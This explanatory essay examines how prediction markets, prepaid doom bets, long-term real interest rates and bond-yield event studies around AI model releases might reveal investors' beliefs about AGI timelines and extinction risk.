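The size of the distortion depends on timing. A contract that pays when a company announces AGI might pay years before a catastrophe. If winners had time to get half the usual value from their money before the catastrophe, the price would be 43 cents instead of 33. The distortion can also raise the price. A trader who expects to lose her job to AGI and not share in the wealth it creates might value a dollar three times as much if AGI arrives. If everyone in the market were like her, the price would be 75 cents.

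A Yes contract on human extinction can never pay its buyer, so m1 is zero and the price should be zero however likely extinction is. The buyer can profit only by reselling it. Forgone interest could still keep the price above zero. With a year to go and safe assets earning 4%, even someone who ignores the risk of extinction would pay at most 96.2 cents for No, so Yes could stay at 3.8 cents if a few people bought it for fun. That price would reflect the interest rate, not the probability of extinction.

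For a distant and unlikely event, the long wait for a payout tends to raise the price, while the chance that winnings will be worthless lowers it. A price of 10 cents for AGI in the 2030s could therefore overstate or understate the probability that traders assign to it.

### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can still bet on extinction if the pessimist gets the money at the start. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms given in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human values has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. He also wins, though he probably couldn't collect, if someone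 deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

Yudkowsky can enjoy his $100 whether or not he is right, which solves the problem of worthless winnings. But the bet is also a thirteen-year loan, so its terms are hard to interpret without knowing the interest rate at which he could otherwise borrow. At a real rate of 2%, the promised $200 is worth about $155 today, so the bet favors him if he puts the chance of doom above 35%. At 4%, it favors him if he puts the chance above 17%. At 5.5%, $100 would double by 2030, so he would break even if the chance of doom were zero. Caplan called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

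The shorter bet described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* is more revealing. The optimist, who put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, paid €10,000 in 2024. Colbourn or his heirs must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. That is a real interest rate of about 20% a year. Someone who could borrow at 4% would gain from taking Colbourn's side only if they put the chance of doom above about 42%. However, the €10,000 went to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports, so he may have valued the money because it could help reduce the risk. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Colbourn had also accepted a smaller bet on Yudkowsky's terms, for $250 against $500.

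The main weakness of these bets is that the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. An exchange normally avoids this risk by holding enough money to cover any loss, but if Yudkowsky had to deposit $200, he would have nothing extra to spend before the world ended. Prepaid bets therefore work mainly between people who know each other, and so far they have involved few people and small sums. Long-term borrowing in the bond market works similarly on a much larger scale, and the same belief would tend to raise yields there.

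### Betting on nearer or more visible events

Another remedy is to trade contracts on precursors, events that would probably come before AGI, such as a high score on a difficult test or a sharp rise in AI companies' revenue. Traders would wait a year or two instead of ten, and their winnings would still be useful.

The difficulty is getting from the precursor to AGI. Suppose a precursor has a 90% chance of happening by 2028 if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 60% chance if it won't. If a is the probability of AGI by 2035, then

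price = 0.9 × a + 0.6 × (1 − a)

A price of 72 cents implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2035, while a price of 77 cents implies 57%. A five-cent error, which is common in a thinly traded market, therefore shifts the estimate by 17 percentage points. The 90% and 60% figures also have to come from a theory of AI progress, because no market provides them. Fan and colleagues found that Polymarket was weak at predicting dates, and a precursor contract with a deadline would have the same problem.

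Some bettors have instead bet on an effect that official statistics would record. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet, agreed in August 2026, on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a deep recession would not be enough. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 on fast growth. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it.

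At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%, assuming a dollar is worth the same either way. If such growth would make an extra dollar worth half as much, the break-even probability rises to 33%. The bet has a much clearer test than a bet on AGI would, but if the fast-growth side won, it would still be paid when it might need the money less.

Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a longer bet that poses a similar problem for Karnofsky. He wins $5,000 if AI has changed the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. The terms list specific tests, but Caplan decides whether it is plausible that one of them has been met. If the change is for the better, $5,000 may not matter much to Karnofsky.

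### Conditional contracts

Conditional contracts could provide some of the missing estimates of how precursors relate to AGI. In such a contract, traders get their money back unless a stated condition is met. For example, people could bet on whether economic growth will exceed 5% in 2029, with the bet counting only if an AI passes a certain test by 2028. The price would estimate the chance of fast growth if an AI passes the test, and a series of such contracts could connect a near event to more distant ones.

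Refunds make unlikely conditions unattractive to trade on. If a trader expects to make 10 cents when the condition holds, and it has a 5% chance of holding, her average profit is half a cent, and her money is tied up in the meantime.

Confounding, in which a third factor influences both the condition and the outcome, is a more serious weakness when people use conditional prices to choose a policy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that works but is politically possible only when many people are dying. A conditional market might then show higher mortality with the measure than without it.

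AI policy could produce the same pattern. Suppose AI systems have a 20% chance of showing alarming signs, and governments halt AI training 80% of the time if the signs appear and 10% of the time if they don't. Suppose also that a halt reduces the chance of a major accident from 50% to 30% when there are signs, and from 2% to 1% when there are none. Most halts then follow alarming signs, so a contract on an accident trades at about 20 cents if governments halt training and about 5 cents if they don't. A reader might conclude that halting training causes accidents, although it makes them less likely with or without the signs.

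These prices are fine for someone who only wants a forecast. News of a halt should raise that person's estimate of the probability of an accident, because it suggests that governments have seen something alarming. Measuring the effect of the halt itself would require governments to make the decision partly at random, and few would do that with AI policy.

### Settling on a later forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues' main proposal is a self-resolving market, which does not need to wait for an outcome. Forecasters give their probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. If that chance is 2%, the market lasts for 50 forecasts on average. When it closes, the organizer pays most participants according to how close they came to the final forecast.

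The payment resembles Hanson's market scoring rule, with the final forecast, r, in place of the true outcome. Someone who moves the forecast from q_old to q_new receives

b × (r × ln(q_new / q_old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q_new) / (1 − q_old)))

where b again sets the size of the payments. If b is $100 and a forecaster raises the probability of AGI from 30% to 40%, she earns about $6.70 if the final forecast is 50%. She loses about $6.60 if it is 20%.

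The last forecast can stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the earlier forecasts and also has information of their own. Earlier participants might exaggerate to influence that person, so the last few participants, perhaps ten, receive a flat fee instead of a score-based payment. Everyone who is scored then has several forecasters between them and the end, whose independent information should outweigh any exaggeration. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough of these later forecasters, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

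This design addresses both distortions because the market can close and pay within days, even when the question is about extinction. However, the proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence, which is doubtful for AGI. The design also has other equilibria, including one in which everybody gives the same number regardless of what they know. Forecasters earn nothing in that equilibrium, which makes it less attractive to them, but tests of related methods have had mixed results.

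The larger weakness is that the payments never depend on what happens. If most forecasters share a mistaken theory of AI progress, a participant who sees the mistake will lose money by correcting it, unless she can persuade later participants.

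## Inferring AI timelines from long-term real interest rates

A bet on the end of the world that is paid in advance works like a loan, and anyone who expects AI to end the world or make everyone rich should want to borrow. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues applied this reasoning to the whole bond market in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term real interest rates would be very high, whether the expected outcome was explosive growth or human extinction. Because those rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was probably more than 30 to 50 years away or the market was badly wrong. They later turned the post into an academic paper, with drafts dated November 2023 and June 2026.

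### Why expecting riches or doom raises interest rates

An extra dollar helps people more when they are poor than when they are rich, so most people prefer to keep their consumption fairly steady over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. A medical student who expects a high salary, for example, borrows to live better now. If everyone expects to be much richer in ten years, more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend. Interest rates then have to rise until people are willing to postpone some of their spending. The prospect of extinction also discourages saving, because people may not live to spend the money.

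The simplest formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much less people care about next year than about this year), and g is the growth rate of consumption. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, σ, measures how readily people move consumption between years when the interest rate changes. If σ is 1, people plan one percentage point more consumption growth for each extra percentage point of interest. If σ is 0.5, they plan only half a point more, so it takes a higher interest rate to make them accept the same growth. (The 2023 post uses the letter σ for the inverse of this number.)

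With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is not far from recent levels in rich countries. Growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists usually set between 0.2 and 2. At 30% growth, the rate is 151% if σ is 0.2 and 16% if σ is 2. Even 16% is far above the real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues used for the post, which had never exceeded 5%.

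### Adding the risk of extinction

The Ramsey rule is a special case of the Euler equation, which allows for uncertainty and death. Let β be the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's, and let s be the probability that they survive until next year. Let u'(C) be the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes C. Someone who saves one unit this year gives up u'(C0). Next year they receive 1 + r units, which are worth β × s × (1 + r) × u'(C1) on average. If saving a little more were worthwhile, people would do it and push the interest rate down, so in equilibrium the cost and the benefit are equal:

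1 = β × s × (1 + r) × E[u'(C1) / u'(C0)]

E is the average over the futures in which people survive. In the November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues write δ instead of s and call it the probability of death, but the equation works only if δ is the probability of survival.

If growth is certain and u'(C) equals C^(−1/σ), taking logarithms gives approximately

r = ρ + d + g/σ

where ρ is −ln(β) and d is −ln(s), which is close to the annual probability of extinction when that probability is small. A 5% annual chance of extinction adds about 5.1 percentage points to the interest rate. With ρ and growth both at 1% and σ at 1, the rate is then 7.1%. Without any risk of extinction, growth of 6.1% would give the same rate.

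Chow and colleagues find much the same relationship between growth and interest rates in several other types of model. In one, people face risks to their income that they can't insure against, so they save more and the interest rate is lower, but it still rises with growth at the same slope. In another, each generation saves for its own old age. They also note that the relationship doesn't hold if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because growth that makes everyone richer at the same pace then gives nobody a reason to save less. In some other models, good news about AI lowers interest rates.

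### Why bond prices can't distinguish doom from abundance

An extra dollar would be worth nothing after extinction or in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already consume as much as they like. Andrews and Farboodi point out that the stochastic discount factor, which sets the value of a future dollar, could be zero in both cases.

Let q be the probability that extinction or abundance happens before a bond pays. If AI changes nothing else, the bond's price falls to (1 − q) times what it would otherwise be. The price is therefore the same whether extinction has a 10% chance and abundance a 30% chance, or the reverse.

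Comparing the bond's price with another asset's doesn't help estimate q if both pay in the same year. For example, if an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one each make a single payment in 2056, the factor 1 − q lowers both prices in the same proportion and cancels out of their ratio. Andrews and Farboodi use this as a test, since a change in q can't explain a change in such a ratio.

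The prospect of a catastrophe with survivors can lower real interest rates, unlike the prospect of extinction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a war will halve everyone's consumption within thirty years, and that a safe thirty-year bond would still pay. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to the survivors, the average value of the bond's payment rises by 10%, and its annual yield falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Chow and colleagues therefore distinguish extinction from the "rare disasters" that economists usually study. If investors mainly feared a severe but survivable AI disaster, that fear could keep real interest rates low.

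### When investors are unsure

Few investors are certain that transformative AI will arrive, so the more useful calculation concerns a probability. If the price of a bond falls to 1 − q times its previous level and the bond pays in h years, its yield, compounded continuously, rises by

−ln(1 − q) / h

| Chance that a dollar will be worthless when the bond pays | Rise in the ten-year yield | Rise in the thirty-year yield |
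|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

Ten-year bonds are a much better test of short timelines than thirty-year bonds. If investors see a 50% chance of doom or abundance within ten years, and none later, the ten-year yield should rise by 6.9 percentage points but the thirty-year yield by only 2.3. If either outcome is possible only after ten years, the ten-year yield should not change. Yields on bonds with different maturities therefore imply a rough timeline, as do prices of Kalshi contracts with different deadlines.

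A chance of very fast growth raises thirty-year bond yields by less than the average growth rate would suggest. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that growth will be 30% a year for the next thirty years and a 50% chance that it will be 2%. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the yield is about 5.3%, compared with 3% if everyone were certain of slow growth. Applying the Ramsey rule to the average growth rate of 16% would give 17%, which is too high because the Euler equation averages the value of a future dollar, not the growth rate. After thirty years of 30% growth, a dollar is worth almost nothing, so nearly all of the bond's value comes from the slow-growth case. A 50% chance of extinction would raise the yield by the same 2.3 points.

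Uncertainty can also make people save more as a precaution. If consumption growth follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with variance V, Chow and colleagues give the formula

r = ρ + g/σ − V/(2σ^2)

If σ is 1 and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5%, the higher growth alone would raise the interest rate by three percentage points. If the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, V is 0.04 and the last term reduces that increase by two points. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the last term subtracts 4.5 points, leaving the interest rate lower than before.

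Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use a more detailed model and get a similarly modest figure. In a scenario where long-term growth averages about 7% a year but is very risky, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point with σ at 1. If the same increase in growth, from 2% to 7%, carried no risk, the Ramsey rule would raise the rate by about five points. A small rise in yields is therefore compatible with investors expecting growth far above anything the United States has sustained in modern times.

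Disagreement among investors also reduces the effect, so even a wealthy minority convinced that AI will transform the world might hardly affect the bond market. Halperin describes asset prices as a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, much like the price of an event contract when traders have logarithmic utility. If investors with a tenth of all wealth put the chance of doom or abundance within thirty years at 90%, and everyone else puts it at zero, the weighted average is 9%, which raises the thirty-year yield by only 0.3 percentage points.

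Weighting by wealth also matters if only a few people stand to gain from AI, because most households would then have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept that this would weaken the effect, but they argue that the newly rich would have the most influence on interest rates. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without widespread benefits.

### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

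In theory, real interest rates should be higher when people expect faster growth, and Chow and colleagues tested this on historical data. They used long-term rates because the relationship can reverse over a year or two. When a central bank raises interest rates, prices and wages take time to adjust, so the economy slows. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates.

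The first test compared yields on inflation-linked bonds with the growth that followed over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. The data begin in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the periods overlap, and the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together, so the chart contains far fewer independent observations than points.

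Chow and colleagues used the fitted line to convert yields into growth forecasts, while acknowledging that this took the line "far too seriously". At the end of 2022, the US ten-year real rate of 1.6% implied average growth of 2.6% over the following decade, and the British rate of −0.2% implied 0.7%. Neither forecast is consistent with explosive growth during that decade.

The second test used surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, which ask professional forecasters in 89 countries about growth and inflation over the next ten years. For countries with inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues used the yields on those bonds to measure real interest rates. For the larger sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against government default.

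The table shows how many percentage points the real interest rate rose, on average, for each extra point of expected growth.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Change since the last survey | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
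| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All sixteen coefficients are positive, and all but one are significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the comparisons of changes more, because errors in measuring the level of real rates partly cancel out. The twelve coefficients from these comparisons average 0.53. More recently, Halperin put the slope at "something around one", in remarks quoted by the economist Scott Sumner.

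In the Ramsey rule, the slope of real interest rates with respect to expected growth is 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. With a slope of 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to real rates, an obvious increase. A rise from 2% to 5% would add about 1.6 points, which is well within the normal range. Expected growth also explains little of the variation in interest rates, at most 27%, and 10% or less in every comparison of changes in the two.

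These results are much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The surveys record ordinary changes in growth forecasts, and nobody knows whether the same slope would hold for growth of 30%. The results also can't show that expected growth caused the higher rates. Chow and colleagues planned a third test to address this, using announcements of valuable new patents as shocks to expected growth. The introduction to the November 2023 draft mentions supportive results, but its patent section is marked "In progress" and has no coefficients. Andrews and Farboodi mention the comparisons across countries but not the patents when they describe the June 2026 version.

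The evidence on extinction is much thinner, because nobody has an independent measure of how extinction risk has changed. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of how individuals respond to changes in how long they expect to live. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy that resulted raised years of education by 3%.

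These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see, but they don't show what happens to interest rates when everyone faces the same danger. Some Cold War studies come closer to showing this. One found that countries where people thought nuclear war was more likely tended to save less, but it covered only 19 countries, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

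### How real yields have changed

When Halperin began thinking about the argument in autumn 2021, long-term real rates were at record lows. That autumn, the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. At that rate, a buyer who paid £100 could expect to get back about £30 of purchasing power after fifty years. The US thirty-year real yield was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over the year and ended it at 1.6%.

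The thirty-year real rate has since risen by more than a point. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put it at 2.75% and called it the highest in 20 or 25 years. He thought the rise since the pandemic probably came from monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He added that technology companies' borrowing to build data centers was probably pushing rates up as well, and cited a bond issue of about $27 billion by Meta. Such borrowing can raise yields even if the bonds' buyers don't expect AI to transform the economy.

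Other estimates suggest that expectations for the longer run have risen too. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary disturbances pass. By many estimates, it has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. Their measures use bond prices but remove the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds. They call the rise a puzzle. They found that news about government deficits explained about a fifth of it, while news about AI and monetary policy explained none.

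In *Basil Halperin*, a podcast interview online by May 2026, Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that the thirty-year real rate was 2.6% and the ten-year real rate was 1.8%. Both had been 1.6% at the end of 2022. A growing belief in doom or abundance within ten years should have raised the ten-year rate three times as much as the thirty-year rate, but the ten-year rate rose only a fifth as much.

The two yields imply an average rate of about 3.0% for years 11 to 30, up from 1.6%. If AI were the only cause, the increase would imply about a 24% chance that a dollar becomes worthless in those twenty years. But investors may want more compensation for lending to a heavily indebted government for thirty years, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from these two figures alone.

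### How much a yield of 2.75% rules out

To get a probability from a yield, a researcher needs to know what the yield would be if nobody expected transformative AI, which no market shows. The next table applies the formula to a thirty-year yield of 2.75%, using several guesses for the yield without that expectation.

| Thirty-year real yield without AI | Implied chance that a dollar will be worthless in thirty years |
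|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 0% | 56% |
| −1% | 68% |

If investors put the chance at 90%, the yield without AI would have to be about −4.9%, which is hard to believe. A 40% chance is much harder to rule out, because the yield without AI would have to be only about 1%, and the actual yield averaged less than that in 2022.

The ten-year yield sets a tighter limit. If it would have been zero without AI, a yield of 1.8% implies about a 16% chance that a dollar will be worthless within ten years. Even if it would have been −1%, the implied chance is only 24%. Such a low yield is hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that AI will probably kill everyone or end scarcity by the mid-2030s.

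These limits apply to outcomes that make money worthless or nearly so, not to the arrival of AGI itself.

### Growth from new goods

The argument also depends on what people would buy with their new wealth. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. The economist Philip Trammell has developed a version of this point, which Chow and colleagues discuss. If growth meant only more of the goods that already exist, people would soon have little use for an extra dollar. But growth also brings new goods. Someone ten times richer than today might still badly want an extra dollar if AI had invented a drug that added ten healthy years to life. That person would have as much reason to save as before, so even explosive growth might leave interest rates unchanged.

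*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection. A commenter accepts that researchers can't read investors' beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates, but guesses that most investors who expected AI to make them much richer would also expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. If so, low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon. The prospect of extinction should also raise interest rates, whether or not there are new goods to buy.

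### Long timelines or a mistaken market

In 2023, Chow and colleagues offered two ways to interpret low real rates. If markets are good at pooling information, transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, and people with shorter timelines should lengthen them. If the market is wrong, anyone who recognizes the error can borrow cheaply or profit by betting that real rates will rise. They considered market efficiency a reasonable starting assumption but recommended treating the argument as one model among several.

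A third possibility follows from Fama's warning that any test of a market is also a test of a theory. Investors might expect transformative AI and price bonds sensibly, while the link between growth and interest rates is weaker than the Ramsey rule implies. The calculations on risk and new goods make this fairly plausible if investors expect rapid growth, but much less plausible if they expect extinction.

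Halperin made narrower claims in 2026. He told the Mercatus Center that interest rates rule out only the "right-tail scenario on a short-time horizon", meaning growth of 30%, or perhaps anything above 10%, within five or ten years and maybe twenty. He thought growth of 5%, though astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. When Benzell and Fradkin pressed him on how much a rise in rates would change his probability of transformative AI, he declined to convert market prices into probabilities and called the argument a "sanity check".

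His own forecasts rest mostly on other evidence. He put the chance of things getting "really crazy" before 2030 at 10% to 15%, and gave another 50% to 80% to the years from 2035 to 2050. The lower figures add up to 60% by 2050. If all of those scenarios made a dollar worthless by the time a thirty-year bond paid, that 60% would add about 3.1 points to the bond's yield. The actual yield is 2.75%, so the yield without AI would have to be about −0.3%. That is possible, since the yield was below zero in March 2022, but Halperin attributes most of the rise since then to causes other than AI. His probabilities therefore seem higher than those the yield implies, unless he expects a dollar to keep much of its value after AI arrives.

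Fradkin doubted that interest rates would give much warning. Halperin considers them a leading indicator because they respond to expected growth before it happens. Fradkin replied that investors would be unlikely to expect 30% growth without first seeing strong signs of it, such as spending on data centers and energy reaching 5% or 10% of GDP. If he is right, people who follow those statistics will notice something extraordinary well before it shows in bond yields.

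## How bond yields move when AI models are released

The level of long-term yields depends on so many things that the effect of beliefs about AI is hard to isolate. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use an event study, which compares changes in yields around the release of new AI models with changes at other times. Other news also arrives around each release, but its effects should roughly cancel out over many releases, unless that news tends to coincide with new models.

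The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Treasury yields fell around these dates, by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The Ramsey rule and its extensions imply that yields would have risen if investors had seen the new models as steps towards explosive growth or extinction.

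### Separating overlapping releases

The releases come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the laboratories that most consistently held top places on Arena. Only major updates to each company's main series of models count. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model share a release date.

Many of the dates are close together. If yields fall in a week between two releases, a simple average counts the fall twice. Andrews and Farboodi avoid this with a regression, a method they take from an earlier response to their work by the economist Daniel Björkegren:

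change in yield on day t = sum of a_j over nearby releases + error

In this equation, j is the number of trading days from a release to day t, and is negative before the release. The number a_j is the typical effect on yields j days after a release. For example, August 8, 2025 came three trading days after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and one day after that of GPT-5, so the predicted change that day is a_3 + a_1. The total effect from 15 days before a release to 15 days after is the sum of the a_j over that window. Andrews and Farboodi also use a wider window of 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on either side.

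The regression separates overlapping releases properly only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up. That assumption matters most in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 dates. On March 5 of that year, seven of the wider windows overlapped. If one of those releases impressed investors and another disappointed them, the regression can attribute the effect of one to the wrong day in the other's window. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this problem but consider an imperfect correction better than none.

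### Could the declines be chance?

Bond yields often move by 10 basis points in a few weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Andrews and Farboodi first use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. They pick 30 trading days at random, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, rerun the regression, and repeat this 5,000 times. If very few of the random sets show a fall as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

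The test is valid if release dates within a year are effectively random. They may not be, because one laboratory might hurry out a model after a rival's release. A second method, the time-shift test, allows for this by keeping the spacing between releases. It shifts the whole series of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days and compares the real result with the shifted ones. It assumes that daily yield changes behave similarly throughout the period, so it could mislead if the bond market was much calmer in some years than in others. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release it includes, so it can use only 22 of the 30 dates.

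Both tests give a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no connection with yields and the test's other assumptions held. Researchers commonly call a result significant if this is below 0.05. But the main tables cover twelve bonds: ordinary Treasuries with seven maturities and inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) with five. If the bonds moved independently, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would be

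1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46

Bonds tend to move together, so the true figure is lower, but picking out the most impressive bond would still be misleading. The correction compares the largest fall among the twelve real results with the largest fall among the twelve in each random set. With all releases pooled and a 15-day window, about 2% of the random sets had a fall at least as large as the real one. Doubling that figure to allow for an equally surprising rise gives a corrected p-value of 0.039.

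With the 30-day window, the corrected p-value is 0.132, which is not significant. The time-shift test gives 0.080 and 0.150. A wider window lets in more unrelated news, so weaker results are not surprising. But as Andrews and Farboodi point out, a reader who can choose the better of two windows should double the smaller p-value, which raises the permutation result to 0.078. The pooled evidence is suggestive, but it would not convince someone who started out sceptical.

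### Releases that brought forecasts forward

A new model can be better or worse than people expected, and pooling all releases mixes the two cases. To separate them, Andrews and Farboodi use a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will be publicly known. The system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They treat a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13.

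Yields fell clearly only around the releases with good news. The table gives the corrected p-values.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ, especially when the second group is smaller. A more direct test is to rank the 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and again by how far yields moved, then compare the rankings. For 20-year Treasuries and the 15-day window, the rank correlation is 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. With the 30-day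 window, the correlation falls to 0.17 and the corrected p-value is 0.441.

This is the strongest evidence in the study that bond investors respond to news about AI progress rather than to other events at the same time. It is weaker than the 0.003 suggests, because the result largely disappears in the wider window. AI news arrives every week, so forecasters may also have changed their minds for reasons other than the release.

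Another puzzle is that yields did not rise when the forecast moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI would match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases with later forecasts, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. Investors may therefore have seen both groups of releases as progress, but less in the first group. However, nearly all of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023. By autumn 2023 the probability was consistently above 95%, so it had little room to rise.

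### Why the odds of a worthless dollar cannot be the whole story

A fall in yields could mean that investors saw a smaller chance of extinction or of a world without scarcity. That alone would not change the ratio between the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, so if the ratio changed, this cannot be the whole explanation.

Suppose a 20-year Treasury that makes a single payment yields 4.5%, and a similar inflation-protected bond yields 2%. For each dollar promised, they cost about 41 cents and 67 cents, so the first price is about 62% of the second. If the chance that a dollar will be worthless in 20 years falls from 10% to 8%, both prices rise by 2.2% (0.92/0.90) and both yields fall by about 11 basis points, much like the declines around AI releases. The first price is still about 62% of the second, so the change in probability can't by itself explain a change in that ratio.

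Andrews and Farboodi find that ordinary Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS around the 30 releases, and that the change was marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more. They conclude that a change in the odds that the dollar becomes worthless cannot be the only cause of the fall in yields. The direction of the price change suggests that investors also expected lower long-run inflation.

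This conclusion does not rule out changed odds as a partial cause. It depends on the two kinds of bond differing only in how inflation affects them, but TIPS are harder to trade in large amounts, so a change in investors' demand for liquidity could also move the ratio.

Splitting the releases by forecast further complicates the result. Around the 13 releases with later forecasts, the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields narrowed at every maturity, often with marginal significance. Around the 17 with earlier forecasts, the gap narrowed only at longer maturities, and the narrowing was marginally significant only at the very longest. Much of the ratio test's evidence therefore comes from releases around which yields did not clearly fall.

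### Other markets

Yields on the bonds of financially sound companies moved like Treasury yields, falling around the releases with earlier forecasts. Total Treasury trading volume was not unusual around either group of releases.

Share prices showed no clear response to the releases. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and at Nvidia, which might seem the first place to look for an effect of important AI news because several AI laboratories use its chips. Apart from short periods early in the window, both stayed close to the average for randomly chosen dates. But Nvidia's share price is so volatile that a study of 30 dates could easily miss a change of a few percent.

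### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model, in which one person represents all investors, to estimate how far beliefs would have to change to explain the falls in yields. They apply it to the real interest rates that TIPS prices imply for lending that starts ten years in the future. The ten-year delay allows time for AI to affect growth.

Changes in expected growth, or in the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity), move all these distant rates by the same amount. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth lowers the most distant rates the most, because small differences in the growth rate compound over time. The releases lowered all the distant rates by about 0.098 percentage points, with almost no sign of a larger effect further out, so in this model uncertainty explains very little of the drop.

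If changes in expected growth explain the whole fall in yields, each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. This assumes a risk aversion of 2 (σ = 0.5 in the Ramsey rule), so each point of growth adds two points to the interest rate. If changes in the perceived probability of extreme outcomes explain the whole fall, each release lowered that annual probability by 0.098 percentage points. Both could also have contributed.

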